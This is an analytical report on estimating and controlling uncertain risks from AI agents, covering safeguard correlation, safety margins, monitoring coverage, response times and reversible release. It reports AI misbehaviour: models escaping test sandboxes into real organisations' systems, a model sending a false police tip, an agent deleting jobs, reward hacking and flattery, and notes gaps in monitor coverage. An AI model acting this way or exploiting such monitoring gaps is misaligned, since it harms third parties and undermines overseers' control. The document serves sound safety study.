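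This takes 21 checks instead of one, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 harmless text in 100 and its mistakes were independent, it would block 19 percent of harmless requests. The true figure should be lower, because the filter tends to give nearly identical texts the same result. Guarding against up to three extra tokens anywhere in a 100-token request would take 166,751 checks.

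An adaptive attacker can avoid the guarantee by rewording the request, which Angell and colleagues found can make a harmful answer far more likely.

### How wrong can the estimate be?

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed information-gap theory for decisions in which people have a best estimate but no defensible probability of how wrong it is. Let $\tilde u$ be the estimate of some unknown quantities and $U(\alpha, \tilde u)$ the set of all values within an error of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the set contains only the estimate, and it widens as $\alpha$ grows. If decision $q$ causes harm $H(q,u)$ and the most harm that the company will accept is $H_c$, the robustness of the decision is

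$$\hat\alpha(q) = \max\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \max_{u \in U(\alpha,\tilde u)} H(q,u) \le H_c\Big\}$$

This is the largest error in the estimate at which the requirement still holds. Ben-Haim recommends choosing the decision with the greatest robustness.

The underwriters estimate that the agent commits one act of sabotage per 500 million tasks, and releasing it remains profitable at rates up to one in 10 million. The true rate could therefore be 50 times their estimate without making release unprofitable. This is a robustness of 49 when measured as a relative error.

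Suppose the company can afford only one of two improvements and requires the expected harm from leaks and sabotage together to stay below 2 million dollars a month. Tighter permissions would cut the cost of an act of sabotage from 20 million to 4 million dollars. Passwords that expire quickly would cut the cost of a leak from 500,000 to 100,000 dollars. The company expects one leak a month and one act of sabotage every 500 months. If both rates can be wrong by the same factor, tighter permissions meet the requirement until the rates reach about four times the estimates, and expiring passwords meet it until they reach about 14 times. Expiring passwords therefore look like the more robust choice.

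Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in decision-making, objects that this calculation considers only values near the estimate. When people know very little, the estimate may be a wild guess, and a decision that does well near it may fail almost everywhere else. He also argues that the theory is a special case of an old rule, maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim's version takes the worst case only within a region around the estimate.

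The objection matters in this example because the estimate of sabotage is close to a guess, whereas the company has logs of leaks. If sabotage were 100 times more common than estimated, the expected harm with expiring passwords would be 4.1 million dollars a month, twice the limit. With tighter permissions it would be 1.3 million.

The company can repair the calculation by letting the relative error in the sabotage rate be 100 times as large as the error in the leak rate. Tighter permissions then have the larger safety margin. They meet the requirement even if sabotage is about 115 times and leaks about twice as common as estimated, while expiring passwords fail once sabotage reaches about 46 times its estimate and leaks 1.5 times theirs. The ranking reversed because of the factor of 100, without any new data. Choosing that factor requires judging how wrong each estimate could be, which is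 much of what the missing probability would have provided.

Sniedovich's objection is weaker when there is only one unknown and the harm always rises with it. The decision that meets the requirement up to the highest value of that unknown is then at least as likely as any other to meet it, whatever the probabilities are. The theory is most useful for questions like this, such as how common sabotage would have to be before the company should withdraw the agent.

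### Several safeguards, one cause

The company can also add safeguards so that one can fail without causing harm. Ziosi and colleagues quote a safety goal like this, "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which requires no probabilities. But a single failure can be a common-cause failure, which disables several safeguards at once.

Suppose each of three safeguards fails to stop a dangerous command 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. That cause alone lets through 1 percent of dangerous commands. Each safeguard also fails 9 percent of the time for reasons of its own, which adds 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent. In general, for $n$ safeguards that each fail with probability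 $p$, a fraction $\beta$ of the time from the shared cause, the chance that all fail is about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If the agent issues 1,000 dangerous commands a month, about 11 get through all three safeguards, compared with about one if the safeguards failed independently. A fourth safeguard barely helps, because the shared cause lets 1 percent of commands through however many safeguards there are. Cutting the fraction of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the share of commands that get through all three from 1.1 to 0.2 percent.

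In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of the same program would fail independently, as software engineers had hoped. They ran 27 versions on a million test inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI safeguards have more obvious reasons to fail together. A company may build its agent and the monitor that watches it from the same model, or from models trained on similar data, and an argument that misleads one may mislead the other. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Safeguards can also share an administrator's account, a supplier, or a definition of harm that leaves something out.

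There seems to be no agreed figure for the shared fraction in AI safeguards, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated numbers for such links. The company can measure some of the overlap. If 1.1 percent of dangerous commands get past all three safeguards, a trial with 300 staged commands has a 96 percent chance of including at least one that does. The trial would reveal only the shared causes that the staged commands trigger, so it makes sense to choose safeguards that work in different ways, such as a filter with fixed rules, a monitor from another developer, and backups that the agent's accounts cannot reach.

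### How progress uses up a margin

A margin below a dangerous ability shrinks as models improve. Suppose tests put a model 12 months of ordinary progress below a dangerous level, and the developer subtracts three months to allow for abilities that the tests missed, leaving a margin of nine months. If the developer tests every six months, three months of margin remain at the next test. If progress doubles in speed, the margin lasts only four and a half months, and the model reaches the dangerous level before the next test.

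In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A safety margin equal to nine months of progress at the old rate would then last 4.7 months on the central estimate, six months at the low end of the interval and 3.2 months at the high end. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it. If the pace started at twice the old rate and kept doubling every year, the same margin would last four months.

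The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate. METR's staff also disagreed about some of the findings, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But other evidence points to faster progress. Epoch AI found that AI ability has improved faster since 2023 on three of four measures. Models trained to reason at length before answering showed a one-off jump as well as a trend two to three times faster. More frequent tests can keep up with a faster trend, but a jump between two versions of a model can use up the whole margin, so developers also need to test whenever they change how they train models.

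Outsiders may overestimate the remaining safety margin because they see only released models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule that out. Developers already use those unreleased models in their own research.

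### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes a safety margin part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers.

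Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer defines measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and applies a margin that allows for three kinds of error:

- The risk may change, for example because the model improves after the assessment.
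- The assessment may be wrong, because testers failed to draw out the model's abilities or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

The Code's reference to past forecasting accuracy lets developers base the size of the margin on evidence. A developer that expected to reach a tier in a year and reached it in six months has a reason to double its next margin. Under the Code, developers should also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, so others could check these forecasts later.

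A developer that signs the Code may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must first add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It must also report its margins and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

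The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no minimum. Developers choose both the tiers and the distance to keep from them, so a developer could follow the procedure with a small margin and a persuasive justification.

### How companies set their margins

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, called for early warning tests with an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the time between tests. The 2026 version uses alert thresholds, which should trip if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, DeepMind may test more often or move the thresholds. It may also move a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but it could also gradually shrink the margin. The framework does not specify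 the buffer's size, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. The first version of its policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. It states that Anthropic cannot commit to meeting these industry-wide recommendations alone, because if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. An argument can include evidence that a fixed level would miss, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when the safety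 margin is gone.

One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improved threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined factor of 9, a year at the doubled rate would bring two years of progress, or a factor of 81.

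On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second a single model. Counting expected progress provides a margin that a threshold based only on observation would lack, because the company does not have to wait for the acceleration to show up in a finished model.

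Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. If AI progress doubles in pace, six months will bring as much progress as a year did before. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This protection depends on the company noticing the change.

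## What do monitoring and reversible release add when a failure was not foreseen?

A company can keep a safety margin only along the scales it has thought of. If the coding agent starts to fail in a way that no margin covers, the company can still limit the damage by noticing an early case and stopping the agent. It can do this without having listed the failure beforehand, and perhaps without knowing how often the failure happens.

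### Failures before a halt

Suppose the company's staff or monitoring software notice each failure with probability $d$, the detection probability. The first failure they notice is the $k$th to occur with probability $(1-d)^{k-1}d$, so the average number of failures up to and including that one is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-d)^{k-1}d = \frac{1}{d}$$

Stopping the agent takes a further $L$ days, the response time. If the agent fails $r$ times a day, another $rL$ failures happen in the meantime. The expected number of failures before the halt is therefore

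$$F = \frac{1}{d} + rL$$

The coding agent does about 33,000 tasks a day. If an unlisted class of failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the highest rate consistent with the 30,000 clean tests, it causes about 3.3 failures a day, or 100 a month if nobody notices. If monitoring detects each failure with probability 0.9 and the company takes two days to respond, it should expect about 7.8 failures before it halts the agent. If it releases the agent to only 1 percent of its traffic, it should expect about 1.2.

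| Failure rate per task | Failures before a halt, full release | Failures before a halt, 1 percent release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 68 | 1.8 |

The figure for the small release barely changes across a thousandfold range of failure rates. It depends mostly on $d$, which the company can measure and improve, whereas the failure rate is unknown. The company can plant known failures in the agent's work, count how many its staff and software notice, and time how long a shutdown takes.

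### Widening the release

A small release also reveals failures slowly. At 1 percent of traffic, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 happens about once a month, so there is a 41 percent chance that nobody notices one in the first 30 days. A company that then went straight to full release would face nearly the same risk as if it had skipped the small release.

The rule of three shows how far to widen the release at each step. If a stage of $T$ days passes without a noticed failure, then at 95 percent confidence the average number of noticed failures in such a stage is at most 3, and the average number of all failures is at most $3/d$. If the company then multiplies the traffic by $g$, the number of failures during the next response time is at most

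$$\frac{3gL}{dT}$$

whatever the failure rate. After a clean 30-day stage, a tenfold increase risks at most about 2.2 failures while the company responds. A hundredfold increase risks 22. If the company could stop the agent within an hour, the hundredfold step would risk less than half a failure, so a quick halt allows a faster release. For the class with a rate of 1 in 10,000, a month at 1 percent, a month at 10 percent and then full release would bring about 1.4 failures before the halt on average, instead of 7.8.

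The calculation assumes that early users resemble later ones. Developers often choose their early users, and OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Trusted partners may find ordinary faults, but they are unlikely to attack the model, so a partner stage without problems provides little evidence about misuse.

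Limited release has revealed failures that nobody had tested for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned.

### When nobody would notice

A trial helps only if it measures something that the failure affects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, but that trial mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. None of OpenAI's release tests tracked flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release and finished about a day later. The withdrawal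 restored the old model but could not undo any decisions that people had made on the new one's advice.

An average detection probability can hide such blind spots. Suppose the coding agent's company uses planted failures to estimate a detection probability of 0.9. This could mean that it catches nine in ten failures of every class, or that it catches every failure in nine classes out of ten and none in the tenth. In the second case, if a new class of failure is equally likely to be like any of the ten, the company should expect about 127 failures from it in the first year of full release, compared with 7.8 in the first case. Nearly all of that average comes from the one-in-ten chance that nobody ever notices the new class. Someone has to think of a failure to plant it, so planted failures probably overstate how well the company would detect failures nobody foresaw. A fairer test would have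 one team build the monitor without knowing which failures another team will plant.

Sampling also lowers the chance of detecting a failure. If the company checked a random 0.2 percent of tasks and recognised every failure it checked, $d$ would be 0.002, and about 500 failures would pass before it caught the first. At full release, those failures would occur over five months and cost 25 million dollars, at 50,000 dollars each. Releasing to 1 percent of traffic would spread the same 500 failures over about 41 years.

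In practice, monitoring can cover a very small share of a system's traffic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic monitored after the fact. One monitor covered all the output of common agent software in which the model reasoned at length. Another covered 25 percent of the more consequential actions by coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic involving tools, and about 0.02 percent of the rest. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all came from the traffic with 0.2 percent coverage.

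Sampling single actions works better than sampling whole tasks when a failure takes many steps. If seeing any one step is enough to reveal a failure, sampling 0.2 percent of steps catches a single bad command 0.2 percent of the time, a 20-step failure about 4 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step failure about 86 percent of the time.

Reviewers' time also limits detection. Suppose the coding agent's monitor catches 90 of the 100 monthly failures but also flags 1 harmless task in 1,000. It raises about 1,090 alarms a month, and only one in 12 is real. Anthropic's system passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. At that pace, reviewers would read about a fifth of the coding agent's alarms, and the detection probability would fall from 0.9 to about 0.18. Fewer false alarms or a better ranking of cases would then help more than a more sensitive monitor. Monitoring also uses computing power,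 as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### How the failures of 2026 came to light

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic started checking its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model practises breaking into simulated computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review took a day to find three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

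In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the review had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

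The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of what both missed, as it did for the teams listing failure classes. The first search found three incidents, and the second found those three and one more. This overlap would suggest that few incidents were left to find if the searches were independent, but Anthropic designed the second after it knew about all four. Both searches also looked for internet access, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

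In late September Anthropic found more cases in which its models had acted on real websites in ways it did not want. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates them as much less severe, with "minimal real-world impact". In one case that its instructions did not cover, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the instructions forbade creating accounts and submitting anything destructive but didn't mention forms.

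The model sent the false homicide tip on 18 July. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website's spam filter had already caught the tip, so it never reached an investigator. US officials have since required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

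The longest gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic did not run its classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous content, to block help with biological weapons on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, which removed evidence that the safeguard was missing. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 risk report.

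Anthropic later had a model check every message people sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors asked to try to break the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clear misuse. At 95 percent confidence, finding none in a sample of 30 still allows for up to about 34 transcripts with clear misuse among the 378. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it also concluded that similar problems it does not know about are more likely than it had thought.

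In several of these cases, Anthropic learned of the problem through something other than its regular monitoring. It began searching for cyber incidents because of a competitor's disclosure. In another case, contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip after several weeks. Once, an agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

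Developers had concentrated their monitoring where they expected trouble. Anthropic watched its internal coding agents and some high-risk tests, but generally only reviewed a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI had focused on its staff's use of its most advanced models and on those models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It has since extended monitoring to more activity in which models use tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

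Anthropic also checked whether monitors it had built for other purposes would have caught the first three cyber incidents. The monitor in its coding product would have stopped two of them. A second monitor, which reviews transcripts later, would have caught a different two, so together they would have caught all three. This is some of the best evidence on how well a monitor detects a failure that its designers did not have in mind. Catching two of three is compatible with any detection probability from about 9 to 99 percent, so the first term of the formula could be anywhere from 1 to 11 failures.

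Anthropic's stricter classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but they flag so much legitimate security work that the company doesn't use them in these tests.

Outside reviewers could find failures that the developer's own staff overlook. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations, including METR, access to its internal systems, partly so that they could "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

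### From noticing to stopping

The formula treats a failure as noticed either at once or never. If reviewers find it after $W$ days, the expected number of failures before the halt becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{d} + r(W + L)$$

In the case of Anthropic's contractors with the key, $W$ was several weeks and $L$ was 90 minutes, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. In OpenAI's September 2026 case, the monitor raised an alarm, but the response was slow.

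On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The month before, OpenAI had set a rule for responding to monitoring alarms, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the September incident, an automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff ended the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

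OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the controls that followed. One of them, Control Room, can stop a research job within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job receives an identification number when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model uses the number to check whether the job may continue.
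3. If a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses its later requests.

The 35 seconds come from temporarily stored permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. The check is in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs.

The table shows how many times the coding agent would fail during delays of these lengths, if it failed once in 10,000 tasks.

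| Delay | Length | Failures at full release | Failures at 1 percent release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's missing classifiers | 11 months | 1,100 | 11 |
| Cyber incident of January 2026, until found | about 7 months | 700 | 7 |
| False police tip, until found | 72 days | 240 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o update, until withdrawal began | 3 days | 10 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's September run, from alert to stop | 2.5 hours | 0.35 | 0.003 |
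| Control Room, from order to stop | 35 seconds | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

For a failure that occurs a few times a day, cutting the response time from hours to seconds hardly matters, and the company would gain more by finding failures sooner. A fast response matters for failures that come in bursts. If a bad update made the agent leak passwords 200 times an hour, there would be 500 leaks if the company took two and a half hours to respond, and about two if it took 35 seconds.

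The company also has to decide whether to stop the agent before it knows whether an alarm is real. Suppose the suspected failure would happen 3.3 times a day and cost 50,000 dollars each time, or about 167,000 dollars a day. The agent earns 2 million dollars a month, or about 67,000 a day. If the alarm is more than 40 percent likely to be real, stopping the agent while staff investigate is cheaper on average. If each failure costs 500,000 dollars, the threshold falls to 4 percent. OpenAI's rule suits the second case, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

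Stopping an AI system prevents further failures, but returning to an earlier version requires a saved copy. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. Anthropic changed the training tasks and continued from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. It lost only three days of training because it kept regular copies and noticed the problem early.

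### The value of being able to withdraw

Economists have a way to measure the value of being able to reverse a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth undeveloped. Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If better information will arrive later, a decision that can't be undone is worth less than it seems, because nobody can use that information to change it. This is true even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

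Suppose the company can either publish its agent for anyone to download, which would earn 12 million dollars a year, or run it on its own computers, which would earn 10 million. There is a 10 percent chance that the agent has a flaw that would cause 80 million dollars of damage in the second year. If the flaw exists, the company will discover it by the end of the first year.

If the company publishes the agent, it expects to earn 24 million dollars over two years and cause 8 million in damage, leaving 16 million. If it runs the agent itself, it can withdraw the agent when it finds the flaw. It then earns 10 million in the first year, and 10 million in the second unless it finds the flaw, for an average of 19 million. If it ran the agent but ignored what it learned, it would expect 20 million minus 8 million, or 12 million, and publishing would look better.

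The value of keeping the choice open is the difference between 19 million and 12 million. In general, if $V$ is the uncertain value of continuing in the second year, the option is worth

$$E[\max(V,0)] - \max(E[V],0)$$

Here $V$ is 10 million dollars with probability 0.9 and minus 70 million with probability 0.1. The first term is 9 million and the second is 2 million, so the option is worth the difference, 7 million.

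That value depends on monitoring, because an option to withdraw is worth little to a company that would not notice a reason to use it. If the company runs the agent itself and has only a probability $d$ of finding the flaw during the first year, that choice is worth $12 + 7d$ million dollars, which is more than publishing is worth only if $d$ is above 57 percent.

The company also has to be willing to withdraw the agent, which becomes harder as customers come to rely on it. A hospital that runs its records through the agent might suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from an occasional failure. Keeping the old version available and practising the switch back to it make withdrawal easier.

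An unreleased agent earns nothing, and the company learns little about how it behaves in real use. The argument for keeping options open therefore doesn't favour holding an agent back indefinitely. With a small release, the company can learn about the agent's behaviour and keep most of its freedom to change course.

Someone other than the developer may also use the option to restrict access. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) records that the US government did so for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it was concerned that people could get around their safeguards. No government could have done this to a model that people had already downloaded.

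### When one failure is too many

Since $1/d$ is never less than 1, the formula always allows at least one failure. One failure is acceptable if the agent deletes a folder that has a backup, but if it kills people or costs a billion dollars, stopping the agent afterwards is too late.

A monitor that blocks an action before it takes effect can do better. The company then suffers only the failures that the monitor misses, a fraction $1-d$ of the total:

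$$F_{\text{blocked}} = (1-d)\left(\frac{1}{d} + rL\right)$$

With $d$ at 0.9 and a response time of two days, the expected number of harmful failures falls from 7.8 to 0.8 at full release and from 1.2 to 0.12 at 1 percent release. After the July incidents, Anthropic installed a monitor of this type in its own tests. It blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the model's command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If a single failure would be catastrophic, though, the chance that the first attempt succeeds is still $1-d$, and $d$ may be close to zero for an unlisted class of failure.

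When the company can't rely on blocking, it can limit how often the agent has a chance to fail. A disaster that happens once in 100 million tasks would take about eight years to occur on average at full release, and more than 800 years at 1 percent release. The smaller release postpones the disaster but gives up 99 percent of the agent's use, so it makes sense mainly while the company is learning something.

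### Releases that nobody can withdraw

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer then cannot monitor the copies or stop them, so neither $d$ nor $L$ limits the damage. If copies of the coding agent did a million tasks a month for three years, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 3,600 failures. The estimate again depends entirely on the unknown failure rate.

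Publishing weights has advantages that the formula leaves out. Outsiders can study the model and find flaws that its developer missed, and customers can keep using it if the developer closes down or raises its prices. If similar models are already public, withholding one more prevents less harm. For a model without dangerous abilities, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control. The case for publishing is weaker when a model is near a dangerous threshold, because users who learn of a flaw can repair their own copies but nobody can make all the others do the same.

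A developer can reduce the uncertainty by hosting the model before publishing its weights. Six months at full release with no severe failures detected, at a detection probability of 0.9, would limit the rate of severe failures in ordinary use to about 1 in 1.8 million tasks. That bound doesn't cover what people might do after removing the safeguards from their copies, which the developer would have to test separately.

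Thieves could steal a model's weights even if its developer never publishes them. According to the rud.is summary, Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says that no developer of the most advanced models can yet stop them.

Other people can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training a second model on its answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model may acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. The original's private reasoning is especially useful for training the copy. In OpenAI's tests, automated attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. At 0.2 percent, about 350 independent attempts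 would have an even chance of at least one success. But copying a model well takes far more than one extracted piece of reasoning. Anthropic's definition of a successful copying attempt requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, about as many as the coding agent would produce for all its customers in a month at 1 percent release. A small release therefore also protects against copying.

Leaked information also cannot be taken back. In the July incident that Anthropic considered most serious, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour before the library's security system removed it. By then 15 systems had installed it, and one had leaked a security company's credentials.

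The coding agent's company can sort the agent's actions by whether it could undo them. The agent can edit a file that has a backup right away, with a check afterwards. Sending data outside the company, deleting a backup or publishing a package could wait for a person's approval. If 1 percent of tasks include such an action and each approval takes two minutes, approvals take about 330 hours a month, or two full-time jobs. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully, so the company should occasionally plant a bad request to see whether they catch it. For less serious cases, the agent could hold each outgoing message or package for an hour so that it can still be cancelled. This helps only if the company can notice a problem and respond within the hour.

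## How should an uncertain risk estimate be written so that others can check it?

The coding agent's company now has measured rates for deleted data and leaked credentials, an upper limit from testing on the rate of other severe failures, a guess about sabotage, and a plan for stopping the agent. Its insurer can't repeat all that work. To check the assessment, it needs to know whether each figure is a measurement, a limit from testing, or a guess. It also needs to know which assumptions each figure depends on and what evidence would contradict it.

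### Numbers, bounds and ranges

The shortest way to write a risk estimate is as a single number, such as one act of sabotage in 500 million tasks. This is easy to use in a calculation, but a reader can't tell whether it comes from a count of 240 cases or from a guess.

A bound with its confidence level is easier to check. If the company states that other severe failures happen in at most 1 task in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence, the insurer can ask for the 30,000 test results and redo the arithmetic. The company has to state the confidence level because the same tests give a bound of 1 in 6,500 at 99 percent. Using the bound as the expected rate in the sum will probably overstate the risk.

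A full distribution gives a probability to every possible failure rate. The insurer can use it to work out an average, a bound at any confidence level, or the chance that the rate is above some limit. But the company has to choose the distribution's shape and seldom has evidence for its choice. In Salako and Muhammad's software example, different assumptions about the shape changed the amount of testing required by a factor of ten.

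The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory in which a belief can be a range of probabilities, which he explained through bets. The experts' sabotage estimates imply a chance of between 0.24 and 38 percent of at least one act in a year. If a ticket paid 1,000 dollars in the event that the agent committed sabotage within the year, a company with that range would buy the ticket for up to 2.40 dollars, sell it for 380 dollars or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. The width of the range shows how little the company knows, but a very wide range may not settle any decision.

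### Words tied to numbers

Some organisations assign fixed probability ranges to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for 66 to 100 percent, while NATO uses it for 60 to 90 percent, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. "Very unlikely" means 0 to 10 percent on the IPCC's scale and 5 to 20 percent on the US intelligence agencies' scale. A 15 percent chance is therefore "very unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's.

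Readers often ignore the official meanings of probability words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on the US intelligence scale. On average, 32 percent of readings matched the scale when people saw only the words, and 66 percent did when the sentence gave the numerical range in brackets. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note did not help substantially. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a similar experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, in which ranges alone also did better than words alone.

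*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that different people read a phrase such as "likely" very differently, though each person tends to read it the same way every time. A writer may therefore not notice that readers understand the phrase differently. Experts differ too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, including one who took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. Some may consider even a 10 percent chance of an avalanche high. People who write about AI catastrophes could easily use "likely" for low probabilities too.

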